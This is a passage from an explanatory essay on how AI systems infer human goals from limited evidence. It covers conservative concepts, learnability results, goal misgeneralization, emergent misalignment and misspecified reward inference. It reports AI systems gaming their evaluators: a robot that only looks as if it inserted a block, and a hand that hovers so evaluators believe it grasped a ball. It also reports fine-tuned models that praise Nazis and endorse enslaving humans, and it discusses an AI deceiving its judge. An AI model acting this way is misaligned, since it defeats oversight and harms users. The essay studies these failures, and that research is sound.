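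Yudkowsky has a similar worry about conservative concepts. Even a simple, narrow rule might allow some dangerous cases, and a strong enough search would find them. Suppose a tighter rule in the example above reduced the harmful share from one in a million to one in a billion. A system that compared ten billion objects would be just as likely to find a harmful one as before. Designers who rely on conservatism to prevent disaster therefore need a rule with no loopholes.

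The concept also has to cover the right kind of thing. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical, so a rule about camera images can't separate them, however narrow it is. A comment on the Arbital page describes a robot that ran into this problem. Researchers showed it how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success and then had it try the task itself. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked inserted on camera. Giving the system the positions of the robot's joints apparently solved the problem.

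A designer could apply the same idea to plans as well as outcomes. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of using nanotechnology, or would at least point out the unusual step so that a person could check it. Yudkowsky doesn't present this as a complete solution. A system whose only goal was smiles on real human heads, and which used only familiar means, might still give people heroin to make them smile.

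### Classifiers that can answer "don't know"

Taylor and colleagues imagine training the screwdriver system on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to learn a concept somewhere between the simplest and the smallest possible. The simplest is too broad because it would include the tiny screwdrivers. The smallest would contain only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, and because the system could never copy any of those exactly, it would conclude that it couldn't make a screwdriver at all. They are not sure that "conservative concept" refers to a single well-defined idea.

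One suggestion is to include only the cases that the learner considers unambiguously positive. This connects conservatism to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps a list of plausible hypotheses and gives an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise it answers "don't know" and a person supplies the label.

With the first three rules in the table, such a learner would accept 7 and reject 8. It would answer "don't know" for 9, which is odd but not prime, and for 21, which only the broadest rule allows. Each label from a person removes at least one rule, so the learner needs to ask at most twice.

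Without asking, the learner accepts only numbers that satisfy all three rules. Because the rules are nested, these are the seven primes allowed by the narrowest rule. The list of plausible rules therefore determines how conservative the learner is. If the list includes "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", the learner won't even accept 7 without asking.

Taylor and colleagues note that KWIK's guarantees hold only if the correct hypothesis is on the list. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. One version allows for the correct hypothesis to be missing, but the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of features. And a person who doesn't know that a substance is poisonous will give the wrong label when asked about it.

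### Does conservatism need separate work?

Christiano (2016) objects that the proposal conflates two cases. In the first, the designers hope the AI will extend the concept "burrito" from the examples to new objects as they intended. He feels "hopeless" about this case. In the second, they have a judge, some process they can run, and "burrito" means whatever the judge would accept given enough time. The only remaining danger then is that the AI is wrong about what the judge would accept.

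Christiano argues that nobody needs to build in conservatism in the second case. If the AI can learn which objects are definitely burritos, it can earn a high reward by making only those. If it can't, calling the design "conservative" wouldn't help. He would leave the problem to the learning algorithm and work on making a good judge.

Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much easier than building such a judge, which would have to recognise every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with or deceive by using a poison its builders didn't know about.

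Christiano thought much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. It might need to be extremely powerful, but he thought it more likely that it would only need to be somewhat more powerful than the AI making the burritos. If the judge checks only one plan in a hundred, it can use fifty times as much computation on each check as the AI uses to make each plan, while increasing total computation by only half. It can also examine plans before anyone carries them out, and look at the computation that produced them.

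Occasional checks can train a system to behave well on average, but they don't stop a poisonous burrito that the judge happens not to check. Christiano also said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a method that would let the judge win reliably.

A related suggestion in the comments on the Arbital page is to make the object most likely to be a burrito, allowing for uncertainty about what a burrito is, rather than the most burrito-like object. Suppose the good examples were all fresh and the bad ones stale. A system with the single rule "the fresher the better" might take freshness to a bizarre extreme. But if it gives 10 percent probability to the hypothesis that a burrito can also be too fresh, it will choose a moderately fresh one, which satisfies both hypotheses, over an extremely fresh one, which satisfies only the first. This depends on the system having thought of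 the second hypothesis. The reply was that this approach might turn out to achieve conservatism, but that this wasn't obvious, and that building conservatism in directly might be easier.

### Why more examples don't correct a broad guess

Positive examples can refute a guess that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. Suppose the only possible goals are "only café A" and "any café". If a helper guesses "only A" and the woman would be happy in any café, her first visit to B refutes the guess. If he guesses "any café" and she wants only A, every visit she makes to A fits his guess, so he could watch her for years without seeing anything that strictly contradicts it.

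In the 1960s, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a formal version of this problem in language learning. A learner sees the members of an unknown set one at a time, possibly with repeats, and guesses the set after each one. Every member eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it keeps guessing the right set. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed if the possible sets include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

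A simpler collection shows why. The possible sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. Suppose a learner can identify every finite set among them.

1. Show it the number 1 again and again. Since it can identify {1}, it must guess {1} at some point.
2. Now show it 2 again and again. Everything so far fits {1, 2}, so at some point it must guess that.
3. Continue in the same way with 3, 4 and all the other whole numbers.

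Every whole number appears in this sequence, so the learner should settle on "all whole numbers", but it never stops changing its guess. A learner that guessed "all whole numbers" early and stuck to it would avoid this problem. However, it would be wrong if the set were {1, 2}, and no further example could correct it. If the learner is also told which numbers don't belong, it can guess "all whole numbers" until it learns of an exception, and then work out where the set ends.

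Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when positive examples are enough. Each possible set must have a finite group of members that doesn't fit inside any smaller possible set. Once the learner has seen that group, it can safely guess the set it belongs to. "Any café" passes this test if the only alternatives are "only A" and "only B", because one visit to each café rules out both. "All whole numbers" fails when the alternatives are the finite sets, because any finite group of whole numbers fits inside one of them.

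The linguist Robert Berwick applied similar reasoning in the 1980s to children, who learn to speak mostly from hearing correct sentences. Under his subset principle, a learner does not guess a set if a smaller possible set inside it also fits the examples. As with Tenenbaum's MIN rule, the learner starts with a narrow guess and broadens it when an example requires it. However, learners that never guess too broadly cannot learn some collections of sets that less cautious learners can.

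Gold's learner considers only whether a guess fits the observations. A Bayesian learner can also treat a long run of visits to café A as a suspicious coincidence if the goal is "any café". The run is then evidence against that guess, though it doesn't refute it, but only if the woman could have gone to the other cafés.

### Agents that learned a different goal

A related failure occurs in systems that learn by trial and error. Experiments on this failure concern the goals a system acquires through training, rather than the goals it infers from a person's behaviour. They are relevant because training data, like behaviour, can fit several goals.

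In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

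The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level. Neither goal is broader than the other, but they required different behaviour once the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such a substitute when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress than the intended goal.

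Their maze experiment comes closer to showing a goal that is too broad. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It may have learned to seek anything yellow, which is broader than seeking yellow lines. But the new mazes contained no yellow lines, so the agent had no chance to show a preference for them.

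Training on levels that separated the two goals corrected most of the CoinRun agent's errors. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze needed more variety. It kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

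In *CoinRun* (2023), a different training method produced an agent that pursued the coin in the altered levels without any reward information from them. But the agent kept learning in those levels, so unlike the original agent, it had seen coins in unfamiliar places.

### Broad traits from narrow training

Language models can also acquire a much broader trait than their training examples show. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered this by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned already trained models, which means they gave them further training on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

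Models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. One of them, GPT-4o, gave clearly harmful answers to a selection of questions 20 percent of the time, and to a larger set 5.9 percent of the time. Without the extra training, it almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The code's apparent purpose therefore mattered as well as its flaws.

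Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a stronger effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers about 40 percent of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

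Training on the six thousand code examples adjusts the model to make each answer more probable given its question. It doesn't model how the questions were chosen, so the fact that they all concern code doesn't count as evidence for the narrow trait, "harmful when writing code", over the broad one, "harmful everywhere". Both traits make the insecure answers equally probable, and, as under weak sampling, further examples favour neither. The model will tend to acquire whichever trait is easier to learn.

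Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad trait is easier to acquire. They forced a model to learn the narrow one by penalising it for departing from the original model's behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) write in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this narrow version fitted the training examples less well than the broad one, and became broad after a little more training without the penalty.

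*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* presents similar evidence. None of 29 training schedules for one model and one field produced a model that fitted the examples at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that the broad trait could also arise from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, much less information than a full example. They conclude that the broad trait is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

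They looked for this representation by comparing the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after the bad training. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active, and they could make a model behave better by turning it down or worse by turning it up. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported that the same training also weakened features associated with a helpful assistant, and that restoring one of them brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1 percent in all the models tested.

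Examples from outside the trained field can keep the trait narrow. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on bad examples from four fields and compared two safeguards. One was a penalty like Turner and Soligo's. The other mixed in 5 percent ordinary, harmless conversations on general topics, which came to fewer than 300 examples.

| Field of the bad examples | No safeguard | Penalty | Ordinary examples mixed in |
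|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4% / 57% | 0% / 23% | 0% / 61% |
| Legal | 41% / 31% | 6% / 8% | 4% / 30% |
| Medical | 35% / 64% | 3% / 38% | 7% / 60% |
| Security | 41% / 25% | 3% / 6% | 4% / 23% |

*Each cell gives the share of harmful answers to general questions, then the share within the trained field. The model was Qwen2.5-32B. Incoherent answers don't count as harmful.*

Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data removed most of the harmful answers to general questions and left behaviour within the trained field almost unchanged. The conversations helped because they showed the model how to behave where the two traits differ. Good examples from the trained field are less useful for showing this. Kaczér and colleagues cite the OpenAI study's finding that medical training could still produce the broad trait when half the medical examples were good.

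The penalty also reduced the harmful behaviour within the field, and it prevented a smaller model from learning harmless tasks that required very different behaviour, such as arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped. The added conversations sometimes made the smaller model's answers less coherent, and they don't always prevent broad misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six models were trained on half bad advice and half ordinary conversations, and one still became broadly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18 percent of the time.

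More recent work suggests the trait may be less broad than it seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 questions. The farther a question lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. That figure may overstate the relationship, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 questions and uses the layer of each model that gave the best result.

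Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced the effect by about half on average. When they told the original models to act evil, harmfulness did not vary consistently with distance from the training examples. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had not simply taken on a general evil character. On this evidence, a model's behaviour spreads well beyond the examples but weakens with distance, much as a learner's confidence declines outside the range of healthy readings.

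*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work implied. Misaligned models' apparent recovery after only a few good examples depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Wang and colleagues' report that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effects of insecure code may need the same check.

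## What goes wrong when the inferred goal is too narrow?

Until a person visits another café, a system can become almost certain that their goal is "only café A" on evidence that hardly supports it. A single such visit would refute that goal, so a guess that is too narrow should be easier to correct than one that is too broad.

### Opportunity mistaken for preference

Suppose the woman buys her coffee at seven in the morning, when only café A is open. Her assistant knows that the town has four equally convenient cafés but doesn't know their opening hours. It sees three visits to A and multiplies the odds on "only A" by 64. But the visits are no evidence for either goal, just as in a town with only one café. If the assistant initially thought "any café" ten times as likely, it now gives "only A" a probability of 0.86, when it should have stayed at 0.09. After ten visits, its odds on "only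 A" are about 100,000 to 1.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only one of two packs of peanuts, the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot uses the usual noisily rational formula, but its normalising constant includes an option she never considered.

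The experiments use simulated grids in which a person demonstrates the best route available to her, and a robot infers from it how she feels about crossing lava and taking extra steps. They measure the damage as regret, which is the reward the robot loses by being wrong about which routes she could have shown it.

| Routes the robot thinks she had | Was the best route open to her? | Average regret |
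|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some extra, some missing | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some extra, some missing | No | 2.06 |

*A negative figure means that the mistake happened to help. Each row covers 24 simulated cases.*

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. But the highest regret in the last row was 24.7, and there the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, both of the person's routes were long and crossed lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she had turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted long walks through lava.

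Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. That advice fits the second row, where the best route was open to the person and she would have turned down the extra routes. It doesn't fit the woman at seven in the morning, who might well have gone to another café if one had been open. Imaginary options don't always make a system overconfident, either. In the grids, robots that assumed too many routes tended to be less certain than they should have been. An imaginary café supports "only A" because it would have satisfied the broad goal but not the narrow one, while an extra route through a grid may not distinguish the possible rewards so clearly.

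Records can also leave out what a person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look poor only because the data omit something the doctor saw. Their method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. For the woman, the smallest change might be to add that the other cafés were shut, which the assistant could then check. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that without such a check the learned reward can absorb constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who takes the bus because they have no car would seem to prefer buses.

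### One decision counted ten times

Now suppose all four cafés are open, and the woman agreed in September to meet a friend at A every Tuesday, which she has done ten times. If she would have been happy at any of the cafés and picked A at random, the probability that all ten visits would be to A was 1/4, so the visits favour "only A" by 4 to 1. A system that treats each visit as a separate choice calculates odds of 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1.

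Many habits lie between these extremes. Suppose that before each later visit she reconsiders with probability f, and otherwise repeats last week's choice. Under the broad goal, ten visits to A then have a probability of

(1/4) × (1 − 3f/4)^9

| Chance that she reconsiders each week (f) | Support for "only A" after ten visits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 275 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,050,000 to 1 |

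If she reconsiders one week in ten, ten more visits raise the support only from 8:1 to 18:1. An observer would learn more from seeing what she does when her friend moves away.

A single decision can still be strong evidence if it commits her to a lot of effort. Suppose A is the distant café from the earlier example, which takes 4 units of effort to reach when the one next door takes 1. If she would be happy in any café and considered all ten walks when she made the arrangement, she would choose A about once in 10 trillion times (with β = 1). If she decided separately each time, she would choose A on all ten occasions about once in 43 trillion times. These odds are too extreme to trust for a real person, but the comparison shows that the arrangement removes the evidence from repeated coincidence and leaves most of the evidence from effort.

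Repeated mistakes cause a similar problem, because a noisily rational model treats every poor choice as a separate slip. If the model gives a particular slip a probability of one in ten, five in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it will soon infer that the person wanted the result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that repeated poor choices cause errors in this kind of inference. People also improve with experience, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even the earlier methods that allow for human error assume a person's way of behaving stays fixed. A newcomer may visit café A throughout her first month only because she hasn't found the other cafés yet.

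### Mistakes read as wishes

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline, probably because she underestimated the work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show what can happen when a system assumes the wrong bias. If the system assumes that she gives too much weight to short-term rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

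Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An account of her is correct about her behaviour if

p(R) = π

where π is what she would do in every situation. Any reward function at all can satisfy this equation if it comes with the right planner. Here are four accounts of a woman who always goes to café A:

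| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Café A | Well |
| To avoid café A | By reliably choosing the worst option |
| Nothing | By going to A whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does in every situation | By taking the most rewarding action at each moment |

Observing her in other towns can't distinguish between these accounts, because π already includes what she would do there. By contrast, observations from more varied settings could break many of the ties between rewards discussed earlier.

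The last account gives her the narrowest possible goal, one that rewards whatever she does and nothing else. It is like the hypothesis "only 16, 8, 2 and 64" in the number game. That hypothesis lost because of its low prior, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to rule out this goal too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple accounts doesn't identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Any account that fits the person's behaviour has to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Adding "reward whatever it does" or "do this and want nothing" to that shortest program takes very little extra code. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds very little, and makes the person seem to be aiming for the opposite of what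 they want.

A more informal argument is that a sensible account of a person's behaviour must be longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of their behaviour contains the prices, but a sensible account must also state how much of each price is due to bias.

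This part of the argument is a conjecture, and its weakness is that a sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. The laws of physics are complicated too, and a "law" that listed every event would also fit the observations, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Even a small difference in length matters, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of program halves the probability. If reversing the wants and the planner takes ten extra bits, the reversed account is about a thousand times less likely.

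Nobody has shown that the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains anything we would recognise as her wants. That program may not divide into a reward and a planner at all. A designer who relies on simplicity alone is therefore hoping that the program captures her wants, which her behaviour can't confirm.

### What can separate wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which desires are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

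Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two such assumptions: that the person is close to a perfect planner, and that the system already knows what she wanted in some tasks and can learn from these how she plans. Both also require her to plan the same way in similar situations. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some noisy, and trained a neural network to imitate how each planned. They then measured how much of the available reward a system could earn by pursuing what it inferred they wanted.

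| How the system models the person's planning | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known wants | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With either extra assumption, learning how the person plans worked better on average than assuming it. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its performance. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning method earned 98.1 percent, while the network trained on known wants earned 86.9 percent. The exact method, however, earned only 8.7 percent when the people were noisily rational. The people were also simulated and the researchers knew their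 wants, which is much harder to arrange with real people.

Evidence about how the person reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that she was calculating from the cards and not from Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. This requires knowing what the steps in her thinking represent, which is easier with a computer program whose parts are labelled than with a brain.

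### Values that behaviour never showed

Some wants never show in behaviour because the occasion never arises. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He calls this the value generalisation problem. A system that credits him only with the wants he has demonstrated takes too narrow a view of what he cares about. The goal it infers is then too broad in another sense, because it permits outcomes he doesn't want, such as a scorpion in his bedroom.

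Predicting his wants from other people's is one possible answer. It works for music recommendations, but de Font-Reaulx doubts that it would work for very personal situations or for events that have never happened to anyone. His own solution relies on the fact that people want many things because those things lead to others. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. We can then predict what she would think of other ways to avoid it. He writes the value of an outcome o as

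V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value she gets from another outcome x. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

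The scorpion is an easy case for this method. Almost any plausible set of human wants includes staying healthy, so a system doesn't need to know much about de Font-Reaulx to get the answer right. The same should be true of most catastrophes. The woman's visits to café A are harder, because she may go there for the coffee, the warmth or the company, and these reasons lead to different answers about the library. Working back from a choice to the reason for it is another inference with several possible answers, and it can go wrong in the same ways as the first.

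Using the method also requires knowing what people believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related difficulty with AI systems. If several models of the world could explain an agent's past behaviour, an observer may only be able to narrow its actions in a new situation to a set of possibilities. The formula also doesn't help with things that people value for their own sake but have never encountered. De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with examples and a formula, not experiments, so the approach is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works on a large scale.

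A system that ignores the difference between means and ends can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example. With illustrative numbers, a person waits 100 steps on average for an opportunity, takes an unpleasant preparatory step with a reward of −1, receives a reward of 100 and goes back to waiting. This averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose a system sees that she always takes the preparatory step and assigns it a value of 5. Repeating that step forever then appears to yield 5 per step, while completing the task appears to yield only about 1. The system will therefore keep repeating the step, and the person will receive −1 each time, the worst possible result.

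Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning from people's choices can lead to this mistake, because people choose with later benefits in mind and the method treats those benefits as immediate. They describe an agent with a learned reward function that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

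### When the right goal isn't on the list

Suppose the woman goes wherever her friend is working, and the friend works at café A. Her assistant considers only goals about places: each single café, any café, or any of the town's sixteen warm places. After ten separate decisions to go to A, it favours "only A" over "any café" by a million to 1. "Wherever her friend is" would explain the visits just as well, but it isn't on the assistant's list. The posterior probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one, so the assistant becomes almost certain of the narrowest one that fits.

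Then the friend moves to café B. The woman's first visit there rules out every goal limited to one café, so the assistant switches to "any café". She goes to B nine more times. The assistant is now more confident, because twenty visits to cafés favour "any café" over "any warm place" by about a trillion to 1. It is still wrong, and its posterior doesn't reveal the error. It would help to check separately how often she changes café. If she chose among the four cafés at random, she would change about 14 times in 20 visits, but she has changed only once.

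Mistaken models of behaviour are just as hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong model of how people choose, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) notes that in continuous settings, the features available to describe a reward limit how well it can be inferred. In one of its tests, the true reward depends on combinations of features, but the learner can only score each feature separately. Such a learner couldn't represent the goal of a woman who wants warmth only on wet days.

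In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the error from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Even a tiny mistake about the effects of actions, or about how much less people value a reward for each step of delay, can produce an error of about 0.5.

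Suppose a reward function subtracts 900 points now and adds 1,000 on the next step. If a delay of one step reduces a reward's value to 90 percent, the two terms cancel and have no effect on behaviour. If the true figure is 91 percent, they leave a gain of 10 points, which could easily outweigh everything else the person cares about. A system that is slightly wrong about how much delay reduces a reward's value can't determine from behaviour whether such terms are present.

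These are worst cases with rather contrived rewards, and a sensible prior would make many of them unlikely. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved. However, mistakes about how people discount delayed rewards are probably common. Most methods assume a constant discount rate, but *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that hyperbolic discounting, which is steepest for short delays, seems to describe people better.

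*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. If a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, the reward her observer learns will work in new settings about as well as she does, apart from the usual error from limited data. But this condition isn't met for the woman who follows her friend if the system can only describe goals in terms of places.

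### What the errors cost

An assistant that is sure the woman wants only A will reject good substitutes when A is shut. It may also send her across town in the rain to A when she would much rather have gone next door.

An assistant that infers too narrow a goal may also preserve habits that the person would happily drop. Marklund and colleagues describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If it concludes that she prefers the taste of vegetables, it will keep cooking them. But if she chose them only for her health and would love some ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream. De Font-Reaulx raises the harder case of someone who smokes because he wrongly believes that it does almost no damage. An assistant that takes smoking to be his goal will keep buying him cigarettes. It is hard to say, though, how far an assistant should act on what he would want if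 he knew better.

These errors can sustain themselves once the assistant starts making the arrangements. Suppose it books a table at A every week and the woman goes along, as she would with any café. If the assistant records each booking as her choice, ten more weeks will multiply the odds it gives to her wanting A in particular by another million. A visit to B would correct the mistake, but the assistant never books a table there.

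## How tightly should a reward learner generalise?

An assistant that books café A for a woman every week may be convinced that she wants only A, or it may think that any café would probably suit her but choose A because a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Both beliefs lead to the same bookings now, but they will lead to different behaviour once circumstances change.

### Belief and caution

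Suppose café A is shut and the assistant could book a table at B. Let p be the probability that any café would suit her, b the gain from booking B if it would, and c the loss if she wants only A. If not booking counts as zero, booking is worthwhile on average only when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Suppose B requires a large deposit, so that c is twenty times b. With p = 0.5, booking has an expected value of 0.5b − 10b = −9.5b. The assistant should not book, even though its belief isn't narrow and it considers the two goals equally likely. It should book only if it is more than 95 percent sure of the broad goal.

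A designer could get the same refusal by distorting the belief, for instance by making the assistant treat the broad goal as only 4 percent likely. But if B drops the deposit and c falls to half of b, p only needs to exceed a third to justify booking. An assistant that still has p at 0.5 will then book, while the one with the distorted belief will wrongly keep refusing.

The distortion also makes questions seem less useful. If the assistant can ask her whether B would do, a truthful answer is worth the expected loss from the mistake it would otherwise risk, which is the smaller of p × b and (1 − p) × c. With the deposit, this is 0.5b at p = 0.5 and 0.04b at p = 0.04. If the harm from interrupting her is 0.1b, only an assistant with the undistorted belief (p = 0.5) will ask.

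Fear of a serious mistake should therefore change c, not p. Yudkowsky's conservative concepts make most sense as a rule for cases where c is enormous or nobody can estimate it.

### Modelling how the evidence arose

The rule is only as good as its p, and p depends on how the visits came about. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) notes that the extra weight on smaller hypotheses rests on an assumption of random sampling. A learner that doubts this assumption can treat the sampling process as another unknown and infer it together with the goal:

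P(goal, process | visits) ∝ P(visits | goal, process) × P(goal) × P(process)

Adding up the results over all the processes gives the probability of each goal. With four equally convenient cafés, the form of the doubt makes a big difference:

| Visits to A | No doubt | Each visit has a 10% chance of being someone else's choice of A | 10% chance that the whole record could only show A |
|---|---|---|---|
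| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 29 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,050,000 to 1 | 76,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

*Support for "only A" over "any café".*

Doubt about individual visits, as in the mixture that Navarro and colleagues fitted to people's judgements, slows the growth of support for the narrow hypothesis but doesn't stop it. Doubt about the whole record limits that support to 10 to 1, because a record taken from A's loyalty card would show only visits to A whatever she wanted.

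The learner can infer little from further visits to A about which process produced the records. After ten visits, the probability of the loyalty card has risen only from 10 to 18 percent. Other people's records are more informative. Suppose the assistant also has records for five other customers, each showing three visits to A, and assumes that each customer was equally likely to want only A or any café. If the records covered everyone's visits to all the cafés, the chance of seeing five like these would be 3 percent. The probability of the loyalty card therefore rises to 77 percent, and the woman's own three visits now support "only A" by just 1.3 to 1. This reasoning would fail if A were the town's favourite, because the customers' tastes would then not be independent.

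The same approach applies to human ratings of what an AI system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because evaluators watching on video thought it had grasped the ball. A system that takes their approval literally infers that they like hovering. If it instead models what they believed, it infers that they like grasping and learns nothing about whether they like hovering, because they never thought they were seeing it.

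Lang and Forré treat a person's judgement as a sum over features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present. They prove that if the person's beliefs about what she is shown span all the combinations of features that can occur, her feedback settles the value of everything the system might do. Otherwise some ambiguity remains. Nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, so they also allow a looser model, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback compatible with the true model. The looser model can then replace the true one if the feedback is rich enough to settle the larger set of possibilities it allows. The results are theoretical, and the proposal to build such models from large pretrained networks is preliminary.

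Modelling how the observed behaviour was sampled mainly guards against unjustified confidence in a narrow goal. It also avoids the opposite mistake of ignoring the evidence from repeated free choices, as a learner would if it always assumed weak sampling. This works only if the learner considers the true sampling process, and considering more processes weakens the conclusions it can draw from the same data.

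### Planning against the bad cases

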